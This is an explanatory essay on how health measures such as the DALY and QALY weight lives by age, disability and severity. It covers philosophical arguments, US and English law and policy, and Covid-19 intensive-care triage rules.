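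Anand and Hanson also doubted the survey evidence and asked exactly what question the people on the tuberculosis course had answered. Respondents might have been thinking about earnings or assuming that older people would be in worse health. In the second case, the DALY would count poor health twice, once in the age weight and once in the severity score.

They replied that Murray's discomfort with the eradication result was a poor reason to choose a discount rate that avoided it. OHE observes that their own case against age weights also appeals to intuition. Homedes similarly writes that the weights are "as subjective as treating all ages and all future years equally". That is correct, but it doesn't support any particular age-weighting curve.

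Another of their objections would apply even if every age had the same weight. They argued that measuring the burden of disease and deciding whom to help require different information. A planner who minimises total DALYs spends money wherever it buys the most health, even if the people who benefit are already better off.

### An age weight that nobody intended

The designers did insist on equality between countries. If they had used each country's own life expectancy, the death of a 40-year-old in Nairobi would have counted for less than the death of a 40-year-old in London. They therefore compared every death with the longest national life expectancy in the world, which was Japan's. For women this was 82.5 years at birth, and for men the designers set it at 80.

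The British health economist Alan Williams showed in 1999 that using a standard life table introduced an implicit weight. Suppose a person in a poor country can expect to live 20 more years, but the table credits them with 40. Each of their actual years then counts double. The ratio of credited to actual years was higher for older people than for younger ones, and OHE reports Williams's finding that old people in richer countries received more weight than young adults in poor ones. He assumed that nobody had wanted this. The explicit age-weighting curve lowered the value of old people's years, but the life table raised it in a way that critics could not easily see.

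### Why the weights disappeared

Many users had already stopped applying the weights. According to a 1996 review that OHE cites, five of 19 national studies connected with World Bank lending used no age weights, and five did not discount. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3 per cent discount but omitted age weights because "children and older people should not be valued less than adults". Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)*, report that major European studies left out both age weights and discounting, and that the Global Burden of Disease results for 2000 appeared with and without age weights.

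The 2010 edition of the study, which Murray helped lead and which was published in December 2012, removed both. Accounts of the reason differ. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that the aim was to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, write that the change came "in response, it seems," to criticisms Anand had made with Hanson. Both explanations could be true. Without the weights, a DALY is closer to a plain count of lost health, and a government can decide separately whose losses matter most.

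The change helped older people less than one might expect. In the table above, a 20-year-old's death falls from 4.9 to 4.0 times the weight of a 70-year-old's. Babies gained far more, since a newborn's death used to count slightly less than a 20-year-old's and now counts a third more. Age still matters a great deal in the current DALY, but only through the number of years a person loses.

The 2010 study also replaced the separate life expectancies for men and women with a single figure of 86 years. Murray's team reported a consensus for this change at a meeting called Critical Ethical Choices for DALYs, and argued that society has no reason to hope for less health for men. Anand and Reddy object that women live longer partly for biological reasons, so the single figure understates what women lose when they die. They could not find a record of the arguments made at the meeting.

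### Years to gain and years already lived

The DALY curve combined several reasons for favouring young adults, though these reasons support different rules. A 20-year-old usually has more years to gain than a 70-year-old, has had fewer years already, and is more likely to have dependants in the years ahead.

Suppose a treatment can give exactly ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. Anyone who favours the young only because they have more to gain should be indifferent. Someone who gives priority to people who have lived fewer years should still choose the 20-year-old. The DALY curve, without discounting, also gives the 20-year-old's ten years more weight, counting them as 15.1 years and the 70-year-old's as 6.2.

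Now suppose the 20-year-old would gain only 5 years and the 70-year-old would gain 15. Counting years favours the older patient by three to one. Weighting those years by the DALY curve also favours the older patient, but only by 8.7 to 7.6. A person who cares only about years already lived would still treat the 20-year-old.

### Williams and the fair innings

Williams defended the *fair innings* argument in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). He argued that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, traditionally about 70 years. Someone who dies well before that age is cheated of part of the share that anyone older has already had. On this view, the 20-year-old in the ten-year case has priority, even though both patients would gain the same amount.

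The simplest version of the argument uses a cutoff, which produces odd results. If the cutoff were 70, a 69-year-old would have a strong claim and a 71-year-old almost none, while a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old would be treated alike. Williams preferred weights that change gradually with how much healthy life a person can expect in total. As an illustration, if the weight were inversely proportional to the years each patient has lived so far, the 20-year-old's extra years would count 3.5 times as much as the 70-year-old's (70 divided by 20). Because Williams counted healthy years, a 70-year-old who had been seriously ill since childhood could still have a strong claim.

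Restricting the argument to age is harder to justify. Anand and Reddy cite a worldwide gap in life expectancy between women and men of 5.8 years. If people who can expect shorter lives deserve more weight, a man should have priority over a woman of the same age, and a poor patient over a rich one. Williams accepted both implications. He welcomed the one about social class, and in a 2005 article he and Aki Tsuchiya asked whether health services were treating men unfairly. Many people who find the argument persuasive about age would not accept these implications, so they need another reason to single out age.

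### Harris and the wish to go on living

In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and that none of us knows how long that will be. A 17-year-old and a 70-year-old can value the rest of their lives equally. Harris therefore held that years already lived do not reduce a person's claim to be rescued, and that a rescuer who prefers one person because of age treats the other as less important.

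On this view, the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old have equal claims, whether each would gain ten years or the younger would gain 60. This requires the wide form of the exclusion rule for age, which also forbids counting remaining years.

The argument relies heavily on our not knowing when we will die, but we do know something about it. A doctor can't say when a healthy 20-year-old will die, but knows they will probably outlive a patient with advanced cancer by decades. If every remaining life is equally valuable whatever its length, a hospital should be indifferent between giving one person three more weeks and giving another 50 more years, which few people believe.

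Harris can reply that the length of a life doesn't measure how much it matters to the person living it, and that someone with little time left may treasure it more. This is a good reason not to make claims strictly proportional to years, but a much weaker reason to ignore very large differences. Harris also conceded part of the fair innings argument. He wrote that dying is always a misfortune for someone who wants to live, but that dying young is also a tragedy, while dying in old age is not.

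### Daniels and equality over a whole life

Norman Daniels, in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), developed an idea that Murray and Acharya later used. Because everyone ages, a rule that gives less to 70-year-olds and more to 20-year-olds can give everyone the same over a lifetime, as long as it stays in force, whereas a rule that gives less to one race gives some people less throughout their lives.

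Daniels asked how a prudent person would spread a fair share of health care over their life if they did not know how old they were. Such a person might put more of it into reaching old age and less into prolonging old age. If so, a health service could withhold some expensive life-extending treatment from 70-year-olds to improve 20-year-olds' chances of reaching old age. The 70-year-olds would have no complaint, since they had the same advantage when they were young.

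That last step fails for anyone who is already old when the rule begins, because they lose priority at 70 without having benefited from the rule at 20. People who have good reason to expect a short life also benefit less from the rule than the average person. Daniels answers that his argument supports a lasting scheme within a fair system, not isolated decisions to ration by age. So a hospital that installed age-weighted software tomorrow could not use his argument to justify turning away a 70-year-old that day, and neither could the operator of a rescue drone.

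The philosopher Dennis McKerlie raised a different objection, that if only whole lives matter, a society could let all its old people live in misery and all its young people in comfort, as long as everyone took a turn at each. Most people would think this was wrong, even though lifetime shares were equal. Daniels can reply that a prudent planner would never choose a miserable old age. But that reply relies on prudence to protect older people, because lifetime equality alone does not.

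### The complete lives system

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel proposed their own system in the 2009 article that compared one 20-year-old with three 70-year-olds. They wanted as many people as possible to live a complete life. Their system combines prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and priority for younger people. In public health emergencies, it also gives priority to people who can help save others.

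Persad and colleagues give the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40, so the 20-year-old comes well ahead of the 70-year-old. Infants rank below people in that range. The paper's reasoning is that an adolescent has received years of care and education and has formed plans, none of which has yet come to fruition, while a baby has barely begun to receive that care or form plans. Persad and colleagues added that most people think an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's.

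Persad and colleagues favour young adults in a pattern very similar to the DALY curve, but for a different reason. They criticised the DALY for valuing age groups by their usefulness to society, and they favour young adults because of what those people themselves would lose. Someone who saw only the decisions would have trouble telling the two approaches apart.

The treatment of infants is the weakest part of the argument. A baby has had fewer years than anyone, so an argument that starts from unfairly short lives should put babies first. Investment in a person's upbringing can explain why it does not, but much of that investment came from parents and taxpayers, so this reason again looks close to social usefulness. Persad and colleagues would answer that the loss belongs to the adolescent, whoever paid for the schooling. If so, priority depends on how far a person's plans have developed,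 and age is only a rough guide to that.

Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar objected in 2010 that the system doesn't specify how to balance its principles when they conflict. A committee can argue over each case, but a programmer would have to choose the balance in advance. Two programmers could both claim to follow the system and still give the same organ to different patients.

### Public support for favouring the young

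Surveys usually find that people would save the young first, often by a wide margin. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked about 3,000 US households to choose between programmes that would save different numbers of people at different ages. For the median respondent, saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. The remaining life expectancy of a 20-year-old American was less than three times that of a 60-year-old, so remaining years alone cannot explain the answer.

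In a Swedish telephone survey from the same decade, Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson found an even steeper preference. Respondents treated one 30-year-old as equivalent to about five 50-year-olds or roughly 35 70-year-olds. With the age-weighted DALY, without discounting, the ratio between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old is about 6 to 1. Respondents to the Moral Machine, a later online experiment about driverless cars, also tended to spare the young.

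These numbers measure a preference but not the reason for it. Erik Nord and colleagues looked for the reason in an Australian survey published in 1996, and found support both for the view that people who have had fewer years deserve more and for the view that younger patients benefit for longer. A planner who accepts only one of these reasons should not simply copy the ratio from a survey. In a 1999 literature review, Tsuchiya found some evidence that people value health differently by age, but very little to support any particular set of weights for productivity or social roles. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* mentions the lack of an empirical foundation as one reason researchers disputed the DALY's age weights.

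People may answer differently when they have time to discuss the question. In 2003 the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund put it to its Citizens Council, a panel of 30 members of the public. After hearing witnesses and debating, the council concluded that health should not be valued more in some age groups than in others. It also concluded that people's social roles at different ages should not affect the decision, rejecting the reason Murray had given for the DALY's curve. It accepted age as a consideration only where age indicates how much a patient will benefit or how much risk they face. The council was considering treatments in general, while the surveys asked whose life to save, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

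## Quality-adjusted life years and the laws that restrict them

The Citizens Council that rejected age weights in 2003 was advising the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new treatments the health service in England should fund. NICE measures benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. QALYs are not weighted by age, but an extra year counts for less if the person living it is disabled. The US government rejected a state health plan partly for this reason in 1992, and since 2010 Congress has restricted the use of QALYs in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. NICE still uses QALYs, but in 2026 it changed the health scores and the price it will accept for a QALY.

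### How a QALY is built

The score begins with a questionnaire. NICE prefers one called EQ-5D, in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each, which makes 243 possible health states, and the newer one has five, which makes 3,125.

Patients describe their health, but members of the public decide how bad each state is, usually without having lived in it. In a common method, the time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in a given state and say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, the state scores 0.7. Researchers ask about a sample of states and estimate the rest statistically, and economists call the resulting list of scores a value set. People can judge a state worse than being dead, which gives it a negative score.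 In the British value set from the 1990s, about a third of the 243 states scored below zero, so keeping someone alive in one of them with a drug would have counted as a loss of quality-adjusted life years.

The wording of the questionnaire also affects the score. The worst level of mobility in the older version was "confined to bed". A person who could not walk but went everywhere by wheelchair had to choose between that and "some problems" walking. For someone with no other health problems, "confined to bed" gave a score of about 0.34 and "some problems" gave 0.85.

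To judge a new treatment, NICE divides its extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces compared with existing care:

cost per QALY = (cost of new treatment − cost of existing care) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with existing care)

If a drug costs £40,000 more than existing care and raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years, it gains one QALY for £40,000. For most of its history, NICE normally accepted treatments costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE also discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5 per cent a year, which the examples here leave out.

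The threshold exists because money spent on one treatment cannot be spent on others. In 2015 a team led by the economist Karl Claxton estimated that the English health service gained a QALY for roughly every £13,000 of additional spending. If that is right, spending £300,000 on a drug that gains ten QALYs means that other, unidentified patients lose about 23 QALYs.

### The same ten years for two patients

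Suppose a drug adds ten years of life each for a person whose health scores 1.0 and a disabled person whose health scores 0.5 before and after treatment. The first gains 10 QALYs and the second gains 5. At £30,000 per QALY, the health service would pay up to £300,000 to treat the first person and up to £150,000 to treat the second.

The 0.5 is part of the benefit measure. It applies to a health state, so everyone in that state gets the same score, and a person's score rises if they recover. PIPC's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act*, a leaflet from a US coalition that campaigns against QALYs, misdescribes the method when it says researchers assign "a value to a person's life". But if the disability is permanent and the drug only prolongs life, the result is the same as counting life-years and giving the disabled person a person weight of 0.5.

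In practice, NICE appraises a drug for everyone with a given condition rather than for each patient separately, so a wheelchair user with breast cancer gets the same drug as other women with that cancer. The two-to-one ratio matters mostly when the disease itself disables nearly everyone who has it, as muscular dystrophy does.

Low scores can also work in disabled people's favour. A treatment that raised the disabled person's score from 0.5 to 1.0 for ten years, without prolonging life, would gain 5 QALYs, while someone already in full health could gain nothing from it. Over ten years, the QALYs gained by keeping the person alive with the disability and those gained by curing it always add up to 10. If the public scored the disability at 0.7, survival would be worth 7 QALYs and a cure only 3. A higher score therefore helps disabled people who need treatment to stay alive, but hurts those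 who want treatment for the disability.

### Harris's double jeopardy objection

John Harris argued that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be rescued, and in 1987 he applied this argument to QALYs. In his view, a disabled person has already suffered one misfortune. If a health service then gives them lower priority for life-saving treatment because they would live the extra years with a disability, they suffer a second misfortune because of the first. Harris called this double jeopardy. He did not think disability was harmless, and he objected to using QALYs to choose between patients but accepted them for choosing between treatments for the same patient.

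Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in 1995 that people would choose to maximise QALYs if they did not know which patient they would be. Suppose the health service can treat only one of the two patients in the example, and you have an equal chance of being either. You would gain an average of 5 QALYs if it treats the person in full health, 2.5 if it treats the disabled person, and 3.75 if it tosses a coin. They argued that a rule everyone would have chosen in ignorance is not unfair to the people who later lose by it.

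Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, uses the same kind of reasoning to defend saving the greater number. He adds that only two of 109 members of the public in one of his surveys would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. But when the choice is between two people, one of whom is disabled, your chance of surviving is 50 per cent whichever rule you choose. The argument from ignorance then favours the person in full health only if you already think that ten years with a disability would be worth half as much to you. Harris denies that this difference in value is a reason to rescue one person rather than another, so the argument is unlikely to persuade him. He also replied that a prudent gamble does not show what each person is owed.

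Savulescu points out that Harris's view would give a baby with trisomy 18 the same claim to a donor heart as any other baby. Trisomy 18 is a genetic condition that causes profound intellectual disability and usually death in childhood. A patient with severe brain damage and very little consciousness would also have an equal claim. Many people who reject the QALY would hesitate to accept these conclusions. But Harris appeals to the wish to go on living, and it is unclear what that implies for a newborn or someone barely conscious. The cases are less of a problem for his claim about a wheelchair user who plainly wants to live.

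Another reply is that the scores may be wrong. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that 54 per cent of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. Economists could correct for this by asking disabled people, rather than the public, to value health states. Defenders of asking the public argue that taxpayers fund the service and that any of them might need it. More accurate scores would not answer Harris's objection, which applies even if the 0.5 is correct. Higher scores for life with a disability would also lower the calculated value of treating it.

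### Oregon's ranked list

Oregon tried to apply similar arithmetic to its whole Medicaid programme, the joint federal and state insurance for people on low incomes. In 1989 the state decided to extend the programme to everyone below the poverty line and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

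The commission's first draft, in 1990, ranked treatments by cost per unit of benefit, using health scores from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. Some results looked absurd, such as capping a tooth ranking above surgery for appendicitis. This happened because a treatment with a small benefit can outrank one with a large benefit if it is cheap enough. The commissioners then sorted treatments into broad categories and moved many of them by hand, but still used the survey. Their next list had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

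Oregon needed federal permission for the change. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the secretary of health and human services, refused it, saying the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. His department objected that the survey recorded assumptions about the lives of disabled people and that Oregon used these assumptions to rank treatments. A treatment that saved a patient but left them disabled could rank below one that restored full health.

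Oregon removed the survey scores, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. The state still ranked treatments and refused to pay for those at the bottom of the list. The federal decision changed the reasons for which Oregon could ration care. Many more poor people gained insurance when the plan began in 1994.

### From Medicare to all federal programmes

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, bars a federally created research institute from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for recommending care. Under the same law, the health secretary "shall not utilize such an adjusted life year (or such a similar measure)" to set a threshold for what Medicare covers or pays. Researchers may still calculate and publish a cost per QALY, since the law forbids only its use as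 a cutoff. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs, contains similar restrictions.

In 2019 the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, recommended extending the limit to other programmes. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican whose son has Down syndrome, sponsored H.R. 485, a bill to do this. In the debate of 7 February 2024, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2023* (2024), Rodgers said the bill merely applied Medicare's rule to payers such as Medicaid and the health service for military veterans.

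The two parties agreed about the QALY itself. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who opposed the bill, called it a discriminatory metric and said everyone present supported banning it. She and her colleague Frank Pallone objected to the words "similar measures" because they thought drug companies could use them in court to challenge almost any comparison of what drugs achieve for their price. Pallone said he would have accepted a ban on "similar discriminatory measures". Disability Scoop's *Congress Weighs Strengthening Health Care Protections For People With Disabilities* reported that the House passed the bill 211 to 208, on party lines. The bill never became law.

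In May 2024 the Biden administration's Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule stops state Medicaid agencies, hospitals and other recipients from denying or limiting care by using a measure that gives life extension a lower value because of disability. In the example above, a state could not use the difference between 10 and 5 QALYs to refuse the disabled patient the drug. The rule covers only life extension, so the state could still use QALYs to measure how much a treatment improved the disability. The rule took effect that July. In September Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn it, mainly over its provisions on gender dysphoria and on care in the community.

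Republicans reintroduced the legislation in June 2025 as H.R. 3864. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) would apply the limit to every federal health programme and to states from January 2027, and would forbid officials to waive it. It also defines a similar measure more fully, to include any that "treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled, or terminally ill individual" as worth less than extending that of someone younger or healthier. As with the rescue drone, this wording leaves open whether a payer may still count the years a patient stands to gain. The bill would also require an annual report on how QALYs harm people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, which presumes that they do. As of June 2026, the bill tracker Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action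 since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

### Protection for patients or for drug prices

More than 90 disability and health groups, including the Autistic Self Advocacy Network and the National Down Syndrome Society, backed H.R. 485. They argued that measures such as the QALY are based on the assumption that disabled people have a low quality of life, and that this assumption limits their access to care. According to PIPC, states refer to QALY studies when choosing preferred drugs for Medicaid, and the Veterans Health Administration uses studies by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private research organisation that regards the QALY as the gold standard.

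Opponents replied that drug companies would benefit most. Congress's budget office estimated that the bill would raise federal spending on prescription drugs by $1.1 billion over ten years, because programmes such as Medicaid would have less leverage to obtain discounts. Rodgers pointed out that the same office expected no effect on Medicare's price negotiations. These statements can both be true because Medicare was already subject to the limit and the other programmes were not. The industry also has links to the campaign, as PIPC's members have included the main trade association of US drug manufacturers. That is a reason to check PIPC's claims, but many disability organisations have opposed QALYs for their own reasons.

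Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a payer calculates that a drug is worth less than its price. In 2018 New York's Medicaid programme used an ICER report to seek a larger discount on Orkambi, a drug for cystic fibrosis. If the company accepts a lower price, patients keep the drug and the state saves money, but if it refuses and the payer can decline to cover the drug, patients go without. US Medicaid programmes generally have to cover approved drugs, as Pallone noted, so their patients are better protected from an outright refusal than patients in England. States can still make a drug hard to obtain by leaving it off the preferred list or requiring doctors to seek approval first.

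Critics of the ban also think it hides rationing. Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein, who study cost-effectiveness, argued in 2010 that Congress was pretending the country could avoid difficult trade-offs. Rodgers said that, under her bill, programmes could refuse treatments that did not work or require patients to try more cost-effective ones first. Officials would still have to decide what counts as cost-effective, and they could implicitly give disabled people's survival a low weight without publishing a score that critics could challenge.

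Disability groups can fairly answer that publishing a number is not enough if the number is unjust, and that a published score may make an unfair refusal look objective. This is a good argument for removing the lower weight, but a weaker one for leaving officials without any stated measure of benefit, because Congress has not required them to show that their other methods treat disabled patients any better.

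### Age and severity in England

NICE gives a QALY the same value at every age, so it does not apply the fair innings argument. Age still affects the result, because older people usually have fewer years to gain and live them in worse health. In 2005, after advice from its Citizens Council, NICE told its committees to consider age only where it was a good guide to a patient's risk or likely benefit.

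By contrast, a large majority of the council's members said in 2008 that NICE should consider how severely ill patients are as well as how much health a treatment would add. NICE introduced a general weight for severity in 2022. It applies to groups of patients expected to lose a great deal of future health under existing care, and NICE measures this loss in two ways.

| QALYs lost compared with people of the same age and sex | Share of remaining QALYs lost | Multiplier |
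|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

A treatment gets the higher multiplier if the two measures disagree. This is an explicit person weight, since the same gain in health counts for up to 70 per cent more when it goes to a patient with a worse outlook. At a threshold of £30,000, the health service would pay up to £36,000 or £51,000 for a QALY, depending on the multiplier. The higher figure is close to the £50,000 that NICE allowed for some end-of-life treatments from 2009 until the severity weights replaced that rule. NICE chose the multipliers so that the new system would cost about as much as the old one, so they reflect a budget as well as a view about how much severity matters.

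The severity weight can also depend on age. Suppose a 30-year-old could normally expect 20 more QALYs, after discounting, and an illness leaves them with 1.5. They lose 18.5 QALYs, so their multiplier is 1.7. A 75-year-old who could expect 7 and is left with 0.5 loses about the same share, 93 per cent, but only 6.5 QALYs, so their multiplier is 1.2. NICE has no age weight, yet a year gained by the younger patient counts for about 40 per cent more. The second measure, the share of health lost, limits this effect, because without it the older patient would get no extra weight.

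The weights were part of a dispute over Enhertu, a drug that prolongs the lives of some people with advanced breast cancer. NICE rejected it in 2024 even after applying a severity multiplier, and estimated that about 1,000 people would have been eligible. The manufacturers said NICE had wrongly classed the disease as one of medium severity, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down*. NICE blamed the companies for not offering a fair price and said that 17 of the 22 appraisals using the new weighting had ended in approval, 15 of them for cancer treatments. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* partly supports the manufacturers, saying that the severity weights gave end-of-life treatments less priority than before.

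### New prices and new scores in 2026

In April 2026 NICE raised its standard threshold to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The UK government had ordered the change after an agreement with the US, which wanted other rich countries to pay more for new medicines. NICE (2026) expected to approve three to five more medicines or new uses a year as a result. It has a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of very rare diseases.

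The higher threshold raises the maximum the health service would pay for the two patients in the example to £350,000 and £175,000, but the ratio between them is still two to one.

The second change did affect that ratio. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade body, explains that NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would replace the value set from the 1990s. Researchers based the new scores on the preferences of 1,200 people, according to NICE (2025). Analysts had tested the scores on 39 past decisions. All 17 decisions about cancer drugs became more favourable, as did seven of 11 about other drugs that prolong life. All 11 decisions about drugs that improve health without prolonging life became less favourable, and NICE reports that their cost per QALY rose by 59 per cent on average. A rise of that size means that a drug's measured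 benefit has fallen by about 37 per cent, although its effects on patients are unchanged.

This is the same trade-off as in the example of a disability scored at 0.5 or 0.7. When the public judges life with an illness to be less bad, keeping someone alive with it gains more QALYs and relieving it gains fewer. The drugs that lost value included treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE concluded in its equality assessment, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), that the change would probably disadvantage some disabled people disproportionately. People with cancer, which also counts as a disability in British law, would probably benefit.

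NICE went ahead because it considered the new scores more accurate and closer to what the public now values. It promised to brief its committees about the groups likely to be disadvantaged and to remind them that they could accept other evidence about quality of life. The change had little effect on the severity weights. In the 57 decisions that analysts examined, the multiplier fell only twice, both times from 1.7 to 1.2. One of those two decisions concerned children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disabling disease.

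NICE reversed its decision on Enhertu three weeks after adopting the new scores. *Breast cancer drug Enhertu recommended for NHS use* (Dowdall, 2026) reports that final draft guidance of 17 September recommended the drug, and *Enhertu* (Woolcott, 2026) links the approval to the change in how NICE values quality of life. The new scores tend to favour cancer drugs that prolong life. But the threshold had also risen since 2024, and the companies had been negotiating a discount, so the scores may have made only a small difference.

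### Giving every added year the same value

In 2018, after years of criticism from disability groups, ICER offered a different remedy by publishing a second measure alongside the QALY, the *equal value of life-years gained*. Every year that a treatment adds to life gets the same score, whoever the patient is. ICER uses 0.851, the average for the US population. Health improvements count as they do in a QALY, but only during years the patient would have lived without the treatment.

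The table extends the earlier example. For simplicity it scores each added year as 1 and uses a threshold of £30,000 for both measures.

| What the drug does | QALYs gained | Equal-value years gained | Highest price by QALYs | Highest price by equal-value years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 years for a person scored 1.0 | 10 | 10 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Adds 10 years for a disabled person scored 0.5 | 5 | 10 | £150,000 | £300,000 |
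| Adds 10 years for the same disabled person and raises their score to 0.9 in those years | 9 | 10 | £270,000 | £300,000 |
| Adds 6 years for a disabled person scored 0.5 | 3 | 6 | £90,000 | £180,000 |

In the first two rows, the disabled person's ten years now count as much as anyone else's, so the double jeopardy objection no longer applies to length of life. The measure also fits the 2024 rule because it does not discount life extension for disability.

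The third row shows the drawback of equal-value years. The drug in that row is clearly better for the disabled patient than the one in the second row, and the health service would pay up to £120,000 more for it if it used QALYs. If it used equal-value years, it would pay nothing more, because the improvement comes during years that the drug itself added. Leaving out that improvement hurts disabled people most, since their health has the most room to improve. ICER publishes both measures partly for this reason, but when they give different results, a payer still has to decide which to follow.

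The measure also does not help people whose disability shortens their lives. In the last row, the drug adds only six years, perhaps because the patient will die sooner from their condition, and the health service would pay 60 per cent of what it would pay for the patient in the first row. Harris would object to that too, because a measure that counts years cannot treat the two patients' losses as equal.

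## Intensive-care triage and the law on age and disability discrimination

In March 2020 hospitals in Lombardy had more patients who needed ventilators than they could treat. A patient with severe Covid-19 often stayed in intensive care for two weeks or longer, so admitting one person could mean turning away several who arrived later. Treating whoever came first would have spared doctors from comparing patients, but it would have given some of the last beds to people with almost no chance of recovery. Other countries expected the same shortage, and within weeks medical societies and governments published rules for choosing between patients.

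Disability groups challenged many of these rules. Several US states dropped exclusions from their plans after federal civil rights officials intervened, and Germany's constitutional court ordered the legislature to protect disabled patients. Tennessee, Utah and the German parliament settled on ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness. This criterion excludes how many years a patient has left, but age still affects priority because older people were far more likely to die of Covid-19.

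### Four rules for one bed

Suppose three people need the last bed in a unit.

| | 78-year-old in good health | 50-year-old with heart failure | 35-year-old with cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with intensive care | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Years of life afterwards | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Frailty score (higher is frailer) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the hospital sets an age limit of 75 and then chooses by chance of survival, the 50-year-old gets the bed. If it chooses by expected life-years, the 35-year-old gets it, with 16.5 years against 6 for the 78-year-old and 5.2 for the 50-year-old. If it chooses the least frail patient, or the one most likely to survive, the 78-year-old gets it. Only the age limit explicitly weights people, because it gives anyone over 75 a weight of zero.

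The Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care, SIAARTI, came closest to the first rule. In its recommendations of 6 March 2020, it warned that an age limit for admission might become necessary, but gave no figure. It wanted to keep scarce beds for people with a better chance of survival and more years to live, and used age as a guide to both. For the 78-year-old in the example, age is a poor guide to the chance of survival but a good guide to the years left. In January 2021 SIAARTI and Italy's society of forensic medicine published a new version, in which they told doctors to consider age only as part of an overall assessment and without a fixed cutoff.

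Some US plans considered life expectancy. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh combined a score for short-term survival with penalty points for illnesses likely to kill the patient within a few years. It broke ties by age band, on the ground that younger people have had less chance to live through life's stages, a version of the fair innings argument.

On 20 March 2020, NICE told hospitals in England to assess adults with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 for very fit people to 9 for people close to death. The score depends largely on how much help someone needs with daily tasks. Doctors had to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for anyone who scored 5 or above. Researchers had tested the scale on older people. A new need for help with washing often signals failing health in that group, but a 35-year-old with cerebral palsy may have needed that help since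 childhood.

After protests from disability groups and a threatened legal challenge, NICE changed the guidance within five days. Doctors were to stop using the scale for younger people and for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess them individually instead. This remedy for disability discrimination protected the 35-year-old, but it also introduced age as a criterion for deciding whom to score. A 60-year-old and a 70-year-old who had both recently begun to need help with shopping could now get different assessments, although the evidence behind the scale justified the distinction.

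### What US states removed from their plans

In the United States, disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Alabama was the first to settle. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), a 2010 state document allegedly let hospitals refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia", and it appeared to allow exclusion by age. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old document was still on some state websites and it was unclear whether it still applied.

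Three further HHS announcements show officials shifting their attention from outright exclusions to the less obvious parts of the formulas: *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) and *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020).

| State | Announced in 2020 | What the state removed or gave up |
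|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 8 April | The 2010 criteria, and any future use of fixed age cutoffs |
| Pennsylvania | 16 April | Automatic lower priority for people with particular disabilities |
| Tennessee | 26 June | Exclusion by diagnosis; long-term life expectancy; lower priority for people who need more treatment because of age or disability |
| Utah | 20 August | Exclusion by age, disability or functional impairment; long-term life expectancy; any ranking by how much treatment a patient needs or for how long |

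Tennessee and Utah kept short-term survival as a criterion but changed how hospitals measured it. Many US plans used the SOFA score, which gives up to four points for failure in each of six organ systems. Its test of brain function depends partly on whether the patient can speak sensibly. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak would get two points, as if illness had left them drowsy and confused, and would wrongly appear more likely to die. Both states told hospitals to adjust the score where a disability would distort it.

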